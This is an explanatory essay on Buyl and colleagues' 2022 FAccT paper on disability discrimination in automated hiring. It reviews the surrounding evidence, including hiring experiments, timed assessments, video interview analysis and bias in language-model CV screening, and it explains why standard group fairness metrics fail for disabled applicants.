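# Buyl, Cociancig, Frattone and Roekens on algorithmic disability discrimination in hiring

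## The 2022 paper and its ethical argument

Automated hiring systems are programs that score, rank or filter job applicants. Some read CVs, some mark online tests, and others analyse recordings of interviews. In *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process*, Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022) examine how these programs affect disabled applicants. They presented the paper in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argue that algorithmic discrimination against disabled people raises distinct ethical, legal and technical problems, and so needs a fundamentally different response from the one given to discrimination based on other protected characteristics (traits, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination). They apply this argument to hiring, where they see an "undeniable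 adverse impact" on disabled people.

The four authors contributed equally and came from different fields. Maarten Buyl was a doctoral candidate in machine learning at Ghent University. His project, listed on researchportal.be's *Maarten Buyl* page, dealt with a fair and efficient job market, and he had already published a method for removing bias from models of networks. Christina Cociancig was writing a doctorate in AI ethics at Bremen, and Cristina Frattone was writing one in EU private law at Roma Tre University in Rome. Nele Roekens was a legal officer at Unia, the Belgian equality body. Frattone and Roekens have continued to work on related subjects. Roma Tre University's *Frattone, Cristina* lists a 2025 piece on AI profiling and the protection of disabled people, and Roekens chairs a working group on AI for more than 50 human rights institutions, according to the European Union's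 *Nele Roekens* profile.

The work is an analysis and a roadmap, meant to give ethicists, lawmakers, advocates and AI practitioners some starting points. Buyl and colleagues did not run a hiring system on test applicants and count its mistakes, so the evidence for the word "undeniable" has to come from other people's measurements. In the slides for their talk, they quote one finding that disabled people are on average about 41% less likely to get a positive response to a job application. That figure covers job applications in general and does not separate the effect of software from that of recruiters.

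*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) questions some people's hope that software will shrink the gap by removing human prejudice from the decision and imposing fairness constraints on the pool of candidates. It argues that disabled people have fared especially badly in the labour market, and that the new systems may reproduce its patterns. One of its examples is a recruiting model that Amazon trained on ten years of CVs and abandoned in 2018 after finding it biased against women.

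### Disability and accommodation

Under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people include anyone with a lasting physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, "in interaction with various barriers", can keep them from taking part in society as fully as others. Nugent and Scott-Parker (2022) quote the passage in their own study of recruitment AI and add that it does not necessarily capture how varied disability is.

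This description treats disability as an interaction between a person's impairment and their circumstances. A deaf applicant's hearing is the same whether an employer asks for a written application or a spoken interview without captions, but only the interview shuts the applicant out. On this view, an employer, or the firm that sells it software, can create part of a disability by choosing a format.

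The matching remedy is reasonable accommodation, a change an employer makes for one disabled person, such as extra time in a test or written questions instead of spoken ones, so they can compete on equal terms. The employer must make this change unless the burden would be disproportionate, and under EU law the duty covers the whole hiring process.

### Why disability is a different case

The ethical argument in the slides begins with separation and segregation. Segregation alone does not make disability distinctive, since racial segregation is at least as familiar. But it does affect hiring, because a recruiter who never shared a classroom or an office with a disabled person has little basis for judging what a disabled person can do.

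A more distinctive observation is that the people around a disabled person seldom share the disability. A girl usually grows up among other women, and a child from an ethnic minority usually has parents from the same minority. A child with cerebral palsy is likely to be the only person in the family who has it, so nobody at home can explain from experience what to ask of an employer or when to mention the condition. There are exceptions, such as hereditary deafness, and many disabled people have built communities of their own, but the generalisation still seems right.

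Buyl and colleagues also point to the physical toll and economic cost of disability, and this is the strongest support for their thesis. If every recruiter lost all prejudice about ethnic origin overnight, minority applicants would still carry the effects of past discrimination, but their ethnicity itself would not disadvantage them further. An equally unprejudiced recruiter who gives a dyslexic applicant the same forty minutes for a test as everyone else still leaves that applicant worse off. Identical treatment is therefore a sensible first aim for most protected characteristics but often not for disability, although the distinction is not perfectly sharp, since pregnancy also has a physical side and calls for adjustments.

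Binns and Kirkham had already reached much the same conclusion, that disability needs its own approach, through a legal argument in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021). Under British equality law, an organisation may treat disabled people more favourably than others, but it generally may not do the same for one sex or ethnic group. Buyl and colleagues add an ethical basis for treating disability separately and apply it to hiring. They also hold that anti-discrimination law does not sufficiently protect disabled people, so an employer's moral obligation goes beyond its legal one.

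Their next point is about information. Disclosing a disability takes trust, and employers often do not know what the law allows them to offer. These problems reinforce each other, because an employer that does not know what it can offer will not advertise it, and an applicant who sees no offer has less reason to risk disclosing. Ghosh Dastidar, in *The AI will see you now*, describes an autistic applicant, Anna, at the start of an automated video interview. The program asked her to disclose her disability if she wanted accommodations. She feared that she would lose the job if she did, and lose the extra time she needed to understand the questions if she did not. This is one case in a news feature, but it shows that automation can ask applicants to disclose through a form, before they have met anyone at the company they might trust.

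### AI ethics and the 82 guidelines

Buyl and colleagues then argue that their own field, AI ethics, fails disabled people, partly because of how the technology works. A machine-learning system generalises from many past examples, and its developers usually tune it to make as few errors as possible on average. People who differ from the typical case have little effect on that average. If one applicant in fifty has a speech impairment, a system that misjudges half of them and nobody else is still right 99% of the time, and a developer who looks only at the total will think it works well. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, a Canadian group, gives the same explanation for why AI is generally less accurate for disabled people.

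Disabled people can be rare exceptions for a system even though there are many of them, because they have a great many different impairments and the system handles each one separately. *Cripping AI* (2026), whose title uses a slur that disability activists have reclaimed, cites the World Health Organization's estimate that 1.3 billion people, about 16% of humanity, have significant disabilities.

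The slides give failing voice recognition as an example of the result. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, had already warned that widely deployed systems might not work for disabled people or might actively discriminate against them. They presented these as risks for later research to test.

Buyl and colleagues also complain that writing on AI ethics mentions disabled people almost exclusively as "therapeutic users of AI". "Therapeutic" is slightly too narrow, because Guo and colleagues name captions for deaf viewers and word prediction for people with speech disabilities as typical motives for AI research, and neither is a therapy. But whether or not the technology is a therapy, disabled people are still presented as receiving what others have designed. A review of academic literature, Canadian newspapers and Twitter, which the Inclusive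 Design Research Centre summarises, likewise found no coverage of disabled people as producers of knowledge about AI or as influences on debates over its ethics and governance.

Buyl and colleagues examined 82 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Only 27% of them, or about 22, mentioned "people with disabilities" or a similar phrase, and none acknowledged that actively involving disabled people could advance the ethical principles. The slides present these results without the selection criteria or the search terms, either of which could change them. For example, a guideline on protecting "vulnerable groups" might or might not count as a mention. The finding that no guideline acknowledged the value of involving disabled people is more striking but also more fragile, since it depends on what the researchers accepted as a proposal to involve people, and a single counterexample would overturn it. Counting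 mentions also doesn't measure quality, because a document can name disability once in a list of protected groups and offer no guidance.

Later researchers also found that disability was overlooked, though they measured different things. Pierrès and colleagues reviewed 72 articles on AI that assesses students in higher education, and ZHAW's *New scoping review shows a lack of ethical considerations* reports that ethical considerations for disabled students are lacking. Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, who study self-driving vehicles, find that disability "remains overlooked in AI transport ethics". *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of AI professionals, suggests how this neglect arose. Early research on gender and skin tone shaped the field of responsible AI, especially the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial gender classifiers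 performed unequally across those two traits. Known examples of disability bias have not had the same systematic influence. All of these authors argue for more attention to disability, so they can be expected to stress its neglect, but they studied different areas and none reports that the gap has closed.

More has changed outside the guidelines. In a toolkit, the European Disability Forum (EDF 2024) explains to disability organisations how they can help carry out and monitor the EU's AI Act. Cociancig, who included the 2022 paper in her doctoral thesis, now also draws a broader lesson from it. In *AI ethics unwrapped* (2025), she concludes that hiring tools need inclusive design practices that go beyond "narrow bias mitigation".

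Developers who take Buyl and colleagues' advice and consult disabled people must be prepared to hear that their product should not exist. While the AI Act was still a proposal, EDF called for a ban on AI-based recruitment technologies. Buyl and colleagues, by contrast, discuss opportunities in AI-driven hiring as well as concerns, and their recommendations assume that employers will keep using it.

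### Consequences or rights

Buyl and colleagues end their ethical argument by reasoning that the understanding of discrimination in EU law is consequentialist, because the intent to discriminate is legally irrelevant. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. They argue that consequentialist theory can help to "re-calibrate our moral compass" in AI ethics.

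The premise is sound. A scoring program has no intentions and its developers seldom mean to exclude anyone, so a law that required intent would miss most cases. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* argues that American courts' demand for proof of intent fits badly when the decision-maker can be a gradient descent algorithm (a procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors). American disability law is closer to the premise than that suggests. The same article cites 2022 guidance from the federal agency for job discrimination, under which AI that screens out disabled people can break the law.

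The conclusion does not follow from the premise, though. If intent is irrelevant, the wrong of discrimination cannot lie in a hostile state of mind, but that is consistent with more than one view of where it does lie. People can breach a contract or trespass on a neighbour's land without meaning any harm, and nobody infers that contract law and property law aim at the best total outcome. Those laws protect a claim that one person holds against another, and an innocent person can violate it. Discrimination law may well work in the same way. Direct discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a disability, depends on the ground for the treatment, which differs from both the employer's motives and the overall results.

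The two readings can give different answers about reasonable accommodation. Suppose an employer can run its hiring software in two ways. In the first, it hires ten disabled applicants but refuses captions to an eleventh, who is deaf and fails the interview. In the second, it provides the captions but hires only eight disabled people. If the goal is to have more disabled people in work, the employer should prefer the first. But the deaf applicant would then have a legal complaint, even though the employer hired ten other disabled people. Buyl and colleagues state the rule behind that complaint in the slides, where they equate a violation of the right to reasonable accommodation with discrimination.

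A consequentialist could count every refused accommodation as a bad outcome in itself, or defend the individual right because societies that honour it do better in the long run. They could also point out that the duty to accommodate is limited, and that deciding whether a burden is disproportionate involves weighing costs. But that test weighs one applicant's need against one employer's means. The employer may not offset a refusal with benefits to other disabled people, and a consequentialist who accepts this restriction has conceded most of the rights view. Krupiy (2023), in *Disability discrimination in the digital realm*, starts with rights instead and asks how the UN convention applies to AI decision-making. That looks like the better starting point for disability, and it is fully compatible with a law that ignores intent.

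The disagreement affects how people evaluate hiring systems. Someone who judges a system by its consequences will compare results between groups, and may stop there if disabled and non-disabled applicants pass at similar rates. Someone who starts from the individual right will want each applicant to be able to request a change before the software produces a score, however good the averages look. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, warn that computer scientists and lawyers misunderstand each other because the overlap between algorithmic bias and legal discrimination is often unclear, and a purely consequentialist reading of the law makes that confusion more likely. The practical proposals in the 2022 slides are broader than the theory behind them, because Buyl and colleagues want both audits that look for patterns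 of bias and systems that recommend accommodations to a human recruiter.

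## How hiring software screens out disabled applicants

The 41% figure in the 2022 slides almost certainly comes from *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), a meta-analysis that appeared six months before the talk in Seoul. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses this meta-analysis as its benchmark for human employers, and reports that it pooled the results of 169 experiments in several countries. Disabled applicants in those experiments reportedly received positive responses at 0.59 times the rate of other applicants, or 41% less often.

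All of these were correspondence experiments, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies and vary a single trait, for example by adding a line that discloses a disability. They then count the employers who show interest. Because the applications are otherwise equivalent, a systematic difference in replies must come from the trait. A ratio of 0.59 means that if 100 applications that mention no disability drew 30 positive replies, 100 matching applications that mention a disability would draw about 18.

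The 41% is an average over experiments with quite different results. Lippens and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true amount of discrimination varies between experiments and estimates its mean. The 95% confidence interval for that mean is 34% to 47% fewer positive responses. A field experiment by Ameri and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues also cite, found a smaller gap of 26%. These experiments measure only employers' first replies to applicants who disclose a disability on paper.

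A newer review, IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, still finds a larger hiring penalty for disability than the average penalty for ethnic origin. An automated hiring system could therefore treat disabled applicants unfairly and still treat them better than the human recruiters it replaces.

### From input to rejection

Buyl and colleagues give three examples to show how varied disabled people are: a CV gap after a long illness, a need for more time on a test, and avoidance of eye contact in an interview. Each can lead to rejection for a different reason.

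Hiring software can penalise an applicant who left work for eighteen months of cancer treatment and has since recovered. A program that reads CVs extracts the dates of each job and can calculate the time between them. If its developers trained it on an employer's past decisions, and recruiters there tended to reject people with gaps, the program will have learned to associate gaps with rejection. It will then lower the applicant's score as if they were unreliable or out of practice, although the gap was caused by illness. A recruiter may share this prejudice but can ask the applicant about the gap. Deleting every mention of disability from the CV would not solve the problem, because the gap is a proxy, a piece of data that can stand in for a protected characteristic.

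Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on this from language models. When a CV showed no work experience, the models they tested penalised disabled candidates, women and Black candidates more heavily than they otherwise did. The result suggests that missing information does extra damage to applicants from these groups, although an empty work history is not the same as a gap in one.

Timed tests can also understate a disabled applicant's ability. The program counts correct answers within a fixed time, and the employer treats the total as a measure of reasoning or numeracy. For an applicant with dyslexia or a tremor, the total also depends on how fast they can read the questions or move the mouse. If a test allows 20 minutes for 40 questions, an applicant who could answer all of them correctly but works at half the required speed will score 20. This can happen without any prejudice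 in past hiring. Fairer training data would not correct it, because the score is a poor measure of ability before any model uses it. A time limit is reasonable for jobs that demand speed, such as dispatching ambulances.

For *Screened Out*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) asked 17 disabled workers in the United States to attempt up to eight simulated hiring assessments of this kind, then interviewed them. Eleven were hourly workers and six were lawyers or law students. Nine participants could not complete at least one assessment because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. Participants did worst on an arithmetic game in which equations appeared in different parts of the screen. Seven could not finish it, nine scored below the fifth percentile, and only one did better. A participant with a brain injury who scored in the fourth percentile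 on one of the games pointed out that they take depositions and argue motions in court. The researchers also presented the study at a 2026 conference as *Disqualified by Disability*.

One of the two websites that hosted the tests offered 25% more time, and the other offered no specific accommodations. For the applicant in the example above, 25% more time would raise the score from 20 to 25 out of 40, so a standard extension can fall well short of what a particular person needs.

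Some participants had trouble regardless of how much time they had. Most of those who were blind or had low vision reported that their screen readers, which turn on-screen content into speech or braille, could not read the assessments. Only two of the seven participants with vision disabilities completed the arithmetic game, and they scored in the first and third percentiles. One blind participant got through a game about inflating a balloon by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which many applicants would not know how to do. An applicant may have the ability a test is meant to measure but be unable to show it because of the interface.

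These results show how the tests can fail, but not how often. The sample is small, and Luria and colleagues got the tests from test-preparation companies and could not confirm that they were identical to those that employers buy. Access problems also occur outside their sample. About a third of the participants in a study by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) reported difficulties with job applications and screening assessments.

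The three faults need different repairs. Better training data might correct the score for a CV gap, if the developer has data on disability at all. A poor measurement calls for a different test or time limit, and an applicant whose screen reader cannot find the buttons needs a new interface. Sheard, who studied how Australian employers use these systems, similarly lists data and proxies as sources of discrimination separately from new structural barriers and failures to make adjustments.

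One large study of a system in actual use is more encouraging. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, summarise research by Kassir and colleagues on an interactive hiring assessment whose scoring models were designed to reduce disparities. In data on 400,000 people, Kassir and colleagues compared candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not, and concluded that the safeguards worked. This complicates Buyl and colleagues' claim of an "undeniable adverse impact". But the comparison covers three conditions and identifies disabled people by their use of an accommodation, so it misses applicants who were afraid to ask for one. The result fits with the 2022 recommendation that hiring systems should help provide accommodations.

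### Eye contact and video interviews

Video interview software can measure applicants poorly and then judge them against a biased pattern. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Surveilling Suitability*. The applicant gets a fixed set of questions, a short time to prepare and a strict time limit for recording each answer. The software then measures the applicant's face, behaviour (including eye contact), voice and words, and uses data from earlier successful candidates to infer qualities such as engagement or excitement.

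An autistic applicant who looks away from the camera to concentrate may get a low score for engagement. Even if the software measures their gaze correctly, gaze isn't a sign of engagement for that applicant. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* describes the same problem with posture. If successful salespeople at a firm tend to lean forward with one arm on the table, a system trained on their interviews will reward that posture and give no credit to a disabled applicant who is just as good with people but shows it differently.

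People also avoid eye contact for different reasons. One of Kameswaran and colleagues' participants attributed their difficulty with it to autistic traits, while another said it was painful on some days. A developer could not fix both cases by adding a few points for everyone who looks away, since some applicants look away because they are bored. The second participant observed that a human interviewer could ask why.

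Kameswaran and colleagues spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States, 11 in focus groups and eight in individual interviews. Nine had taken an AI interview. The researchers showed participants a vendor's marketing video, then explained step by step what such systems measure and how they turn the measurements into scores. This let people who had never taken an AI interview comment, but the explanation may have shaped their answers. The study is good evidence of what disabled applicants expect and fear, but it does not show that avoiding eye contact lowered anyone's score.

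It also identifies a drawback of recorded interviews that the 2022 slides do not mention. Disabled applicants use interviews to judge whether they could work for an employer. One participant, who has cerebral palsy and walks with a limp, takes it as a good sign when an interviewer offers a choice between the stairs and the lift. A recorded interview gives her no such clue, which makes it harder to build the trust that Buyl and colleagues consider necessary for disclosing a disability. A few participants liked recording their answers at a convenient time and in a familiar place, though.

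In Luria and colleagues' study, fourteen of the participants each recorded nine video answers, and software assigned an emotion to each answer. It labelled only two answers "happy", both from the same person, whose other seven it labelled "disgust". Across all fourteen people, 40% of the labels were "neutral" and 18% were "angry". These labels would have been useless to an employer looking for cheerful staff. Without results for non-disabled people, it is impossible to tell whether the software was worse at reading disabled people's faces or poor at reading everyone's. But no program could have read one participant's mood from their expression, because a shotgun injury had left them unable to smile or frown.

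### Language models that judge applicants

Buyl and colleagues gave their talk five months before the release of ChatGPT, and their examples of hiring systems are CV screening and interview analysis. Experiments with language models therefore test their thesis on a technology they did not examine.

In the earliest of these experiments, Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to rank two versions of a CV for a research job. The CV belonged to one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student. The second version added only four items, all connected with disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. It was arguably the stronger CV, yet GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. The results varied with the disability named. In ten trials each, the CV that mentioned autism never came first, the one that mentioned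 deafness came first once, and those that mentioned blindness or simply "disability" came first five times.

GPT-4's written explanations suggest why. It described the candidate's research as narrow, for example, and found less evidence of leadership in the autism version, even though that version listed an extra leadership award. The researchers then customised GPT-4 with instructions to avoid ableism (prejudice against disabled people) and follow principles of disability justice. The customised version ranked the enhanced CV first in 37 of 60 trials, so the instructions evidently helped, but the result for depression stayed at two out of ten. The experiment used one CV, one vacancy and ten trials per condition, so it showed that the bias could occur but not how common it was across jobs or models.

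In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss an applicant for a job as a teacher or software developer. The candidates differed in disability, gender, nationality and, in the Indian scenarios, caste. Another model checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm, such as treating the candidate as incapable or valuing them mainly for the sake of diversity. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, against 43.3% where the profile mentioned no such identity. The harms that can apply to any marginalised group were more common when disabled candidates were also women or Dalits, members of a historically oppressed caste.

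The 99.7% figure is less alarming than it looks because the study defines harm very broadly. One example of harm is a manager's remark that "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else". Another category covers offers of help to candidates who have not expressed a need for it. Some of these remarks are patronising, but an employer who never raises the subject of assistive technology may also fail to provide it. Some of the accommodations that Buyl and colleagues want software to recommend would probably count as harms under these definitions. The study also did not measure whether the models would reject disabled candidates more often.

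Wang and colleagues did measure selection, on a much larger scale. They tested 29 models on 177 American occupations, and each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. Every CV stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. The analysis adjusted for differences in qualifications. Aligned models, which had been trained further to fit human norms and preferences, chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified non-disabled ones. They chose women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. The 6% figure is an average, and some models favoured disabled candidates.

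To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models before and after it. Alignment increased the advantages of women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and worsened the penalty for disability by 152%. That percentage is large because the original penalty was small. The figures imply that the penalty rose from about 3% to about 8% in the paired models.

This is the strongest later support for the 2022 thesis that disability needs its own approach, since the same training moved results for disability in the opposite direction from those for race and gender. One possible reason is that the training material gives disability less attention. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% rarer than such content about gender and 40% rarer than such content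 about race. Wang and colleagues also suggest that norms of equal treatment suit race and gender better than disability. Neither explanation is proven, because they did not test whether changing the training data would remove the penalty.

The same study found a 6% penalty, far smaller than the 41% found among human employers, which complicates any claim that automation makes hiring worse for disabled people. The two figures are not fully comparable, however, because the models had to choose one of two candidates, whereas a real employer can ignore both. More importantly, the experiment measured how models respond to a statement that someone has a disability. It did not vary employment gaps or require candidates to take a timed test or appear on camera. A system that ignored the statement could still reject the applicants in all three of Buyl and colleagues' examples.

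## Why standard fairness methods fall short for disability

Developers who find that hiring software disadvantages a group usually turn to group fairness methods, which compare a system's decisions or errors between groups. The simplest test is demographic parity. It requires the software to select the same share of each group:

P(selected | group a) = P(selected | group b)

The left side is the probability that the software selects an applicant from group a. If it shortlists 20% of the men who apply, it must also shortlist 20% of the women. Equal opportunity applies the same rule to qualified applicants only:

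P(selected | qualified, group a) = P(selected | qualified, group b)

Under this test, an employer may shortlist a smaller share of women than of men if a smaller share of the women are qualified, as long as a qualified woman has the same chance of being shortlisted as a qualified man.

Both tests need a record of each applicant's group and reduce each group to a single rate. Most techniques for correcting a system that fails a test also need group labels. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 such techniques from research on hiring. Eight need labels, either in the training data or for every applicant the system ranks. The other four rely on clues such as gendered words, names and faces, and few disabilities leave a clue on a CV that is as easy to find.

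### Equal rates that hide exclusion

An invented example shows how an employer can pass both tests and still exclude people. Nine hundred non-disabled people and 100 disabled people take a timed test of 40 questions, and the software selects everyone who gets at least 30 right. It selects 180 of the non-disabled applicants, or 20%. Sixty of the disabled applicants have conditions that don't affect their performance on this test, such as a missing leg, and they pass at the same rate, so 12 are selected. The other 40 need more time. None of them gets more than 20 answers right in the time allowed, so none is selected.

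The overall rate for disabled applicants is therefore 12%, and the software fails demographic parity. The developer responds by lowering the cut-off for disabled applicants until 20 of them pass, so that parity holds exactly, at 20% for each group. But the eight extra people all come from the 60, because they had the next highest scores. A cut-off of 25 might let more of the 60 pass, but still none of the 40. The first of the 40 could pass only at a cut-off of 20, and by then the software would also accept people who had all the time they needed and got half the answers wrong.

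Equal opportunity does no better. Suppose half the people in each category could do the job well (450 of the non-disabled applicants, 30 of the 60 and 20 of the 40), and the software selects only people who can. It then selects 40% of the qualified applicants in both groups, 180 of the 450 non-disabled and 20 of the 50 disabled. Yet it picks two-thirds of the qualified people among the 60 and nobody among the 40. A real employer would not know that 20 of the 40 were qualified, because it finds out how well people do a job only by hiring them. If it relies on test scores instead, it will record all 40 as unqualified and leave them out of the calculation.

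More elaborate corrections can fail in the same way. Group norming, which Fabris and colleagues describe but advise against, rescales each applicant's score against the average for their group. In the example, the low scores of the 40 would pull down the average for disabled applicants and inflate the rescaled scores of the other 60. LinkedIn uses a re-ranking method to give women and men a set share of the top places in its search results. The method fills each group's share with that group's highest scorers. If an employer applied it to disability, the disabled applicants in the top places would again come from the 60.

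Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, call this weakness "fairness gerrymandering", a term from Kearns and colleagues. A system can treat some members of a disadvantaged group badly and still appear fair if it favours other members enough to raise the group's average. Averages can also suggest discrimination that disappears when the data are broken down further. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants, but women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie show. Their overall rate was lower because they were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

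Trewin's *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) described the problem in hiring four years before Buyl and colleagues spoke in Seoul. In Trewin's example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and the software picks 20 for interview. Parity requires one disabled interviewee, which the employer can achieve even if a poorly designed online test excludes all five applicants who use a screen reader or magnifier. Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, argued that fairness for disabled people differs from fairness by race, gender or age mainly because disability is extremely diverse and people often keep it private for fear of discrimination. Trewin anticipated the technical part of the 2022 thesis, but Buyl and colleagues go further by proposing a replacement for the group label.

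### Small groups and missing data

Testing applicants with each disability separately, such as blind applicants, autistic applicants and applicants with epilepsy, is unreliable when the groups are small, because small groups can produce extreme results by chance. If the software gives every applicant a 20% chance of selection, the probability that it selects nobody from a group of ten is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). An auditor who divides 100 disabled applicants into ten groups of ten should therefore expect about one group to have no selections, even if the software is fair.

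If 20% of applicants normally succeed, a group needs at least 14 members before the probability that all of them fail by chance drops below 5%. An auditor would need far more people, roughly 100, to reliably detect subtler discrimination, such as a system that halves the group's chances to 10%. Few employers will have 100 applicants with epilepsy for one vacancy. They could pool several years of applications, but only if the test and the software stayed the same.

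People can also have several disabilities at once. Buyl and De Bie point out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially as an auditor adds characteristics. Ten yes-or-no questions about disability produce 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of applicants in the example.

All of this assumes that the employer knows who is disabled. Suppose that 30 of the 60 disclose their disability, including ten of the 20 who were selected, and that none of the 40 disclose theirs. The employer's records show that the software selected ten of 30 disabled applicants, or 33%. Everyone else counts as non-disabled, and their selection rate is 190 out of 970, or just under 20%. An audit would suggest that the software favours disabled people, although the software rejected every applicant who needed more time.

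The distortion can also go in the opposite direction if the people who most need an adjustment are the ones who disclose. An auditor who does not know why people disclosed cannot tell in which direction the figures are skewed. Applicants have reasons to stay silent besides the fear of rejection. Trewin cites reports that ACT, which runs college admission tests in the US, passed information about applicants' disabilities to colleges and sold it to third parties. Buyl and De Bie report that people hesitate to share sensitive data mostly because they doubt it will be used to their benefit.

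Researchers also lack data on disability. Fabris and colleagues found 20 datasets in research on fair hiring algorithms, and none records disability. Gender is by far the most common protected characteristic in them, and six cover race or ethnicity. Several consist of recorded interviews, from which a model can detect a disability, but without disability labels researchers can't check how the model uses that information. They therefore can't use these datasets to test whether a method that reduces a gender gap also helps disabled applicants.

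Other protected characteristics share some of these difficulties. Buyl and De Bie argue that most of them resist neat categories, because people experience gender and sexual orientation privately, and ethnic labels are subjective and change with time and place. They cite the 2022 paper for the claim that disability is "highly heterogeneous", but as one example among several. This is in tension with the 2022 paper's claim that disability needs a fundamentally different approach. In the slides, Buyl and colleagues contrast the variety of disabilities with the homogeneous treatment of discrimination against other groups, but Buyl's later work suggests that this treatment is too crude for those groups too.

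Statistically, disability is probably an extreme case of a general problem, but the difference is still large in practice. Trewin, who worked at IBM, reports that the company balanced the training data for its face-analysis software after the *Gender Shades* study and reduced the disparity in errors by an order of magnitude. Trewin doubts that this would be as easy for disability, because no dataset can contain enough examples of every type and degree.

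### Subgroup and individual fairness

Instead of comparing a few broad groups, the subgroup fairness methods studied by Kearns and colleagues check many overlapping subgroups for any that the system treats badly. They would catch the exclusion of the 40 if the employer had recorded who needed more time. If it recorded only who was disabled, these methods cannot tell the 40 from the 60.

Individual fairness does away with groups. It requires a system to treat any two people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter for the task. One common way to write this is:

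|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how much applicants x and y differ in relevant respects, and their scores may differ by no more than that. Trewin sees an important advantage for disability, because an auditor can compare applicants with similar experience and ability without anyone having to disclose a disability. But research on hiring has barely explored the idea, and Fabris and colleagues found only one article on it.

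The result depends on d, the auditor's measure of the difference between two people. Suppose two applicants are equally good at arithmetic, but one needs twice as long to read the questions. If d compares their scores on the timed test, they look very different, and the system may rank them far apart without breaking the rule. If d compares their true ability, the system is plainly unfair, but the employer gave the test because it did not know their true ability. Buyl and De Bie argue more generally that anyone who had an unbiased way to tell whether two people were similar could use it to make the decision itself, so finding one is as hard as building a fair system.

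That is a good argument against relying on individual fairness alone. It is weaker against a partial version, in which an auditor needs to know only that certain pairs of applicants should receive the same score. A CV with an eighteen-month gap for illness should do as well as the same CV without the gap, and an interview answer should get the same mark whether the speaker looks at the camera or at the floor. An auditor can construct such pairs without measuring anyone's true ability. This is harder when people disagree about whether a difference, such as working speed, matters for the job.

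### Modelling limitations instead of groups

Buyl and colleagues suggest building a technical model of the limitations that may result from a disability. As described in the slides, the model would determine which limitations to consider, how much each one matters for the assessment, and how to accommodate it.

A hand tremor can slow an applicant's precise mouse movements in an online numeracy test. This has no bearing on numeracy, so it should not affect the result, and the employer can let the applicant type the answers or have more time. If the same person applied to repair watches, the tremor could matter a great deal. A "disabled" label would be identical in both applications and would not help the employer assess either one.

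This approach fits the UN definition of disability better than group labels do, because a permanent yes or no in a database cannot capture something that changes from one test to the next. In the slides for a later talk, Buyl and De Bie use disability, as the UN defines it, as an example of an identity that is hard to sort into categories.

A model of limitations could also ease the problem of small numbers, although Buyl and colleagues do not make this argument in the slides. The 40 applicants who need more time might include people with dyslexia, tremors, brain injuries and low vision, with too few in each group to audit separately but enough to audit together. If the software gave each applicant a 20% chance of passing, it would reject all 40 only about once in 7,500 times. An auditor who knew to group them by this need could therefore be confident that something was wrong if all 40 were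 rejected.

Buyl and colleagues warn that a poor model could be too vague to be relevant or too rigid to allow for nuance. An employer cannot tell from a category such as "difficulty concentrating" whether to offer a quiet room, a break or a different test. A rule that always gives people with dyslexia 25% more time is precise, but it will be wrong for many of them. Trewin quotes a saying from the autism community about this kind of variation: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." A developer who adds detail to avoid vagueness also creates more rules that can be wrong.

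Their third concern is the ethics of standardisation. To list limitations, a developer has to decide what counts as normal performance and describe people by how far they fall short of it. That could bring back the idea that disability is a defect in the person, which the UN definition was meant to replace. A detailed model also requires more private information than a yes-or-no label, so it could make applicants even less willing to disclose. Employers could avoid much of this by asking what applicants need instead of asking for a diagnosis. An applicant who asks to answer in writing gives the employer enough information to adapt the interview, and reveals less than a medical history would.

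### What software can do about accommodation

If a model could identify a limitation and the right response to it, software might accommodate an applicant automatically, for example by raising a score or extending a time limit. Buyl and colleagues see several obstacles to this, and they give depression as an example of a condition that defeats automatic adjustment. Depression may slow one applicant's answers, flatten another's voice in a recorded interview and leave a third with a gap in employment, and its effects can change from week to week.

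Passing such cases to a human is costly and, as Buyl and colleagues note, does not necessarily give a better result. Some evidence for this comes from a criminal justice experiment by Green and Chen, described by Buyl and De Bie, in which participants saw an algorithm's assessment of a defendant before giving their own. On average, they rated Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did, and white defendants as less risky. The experiment did not concern disability or hiring, but it shows that human review can add bias.

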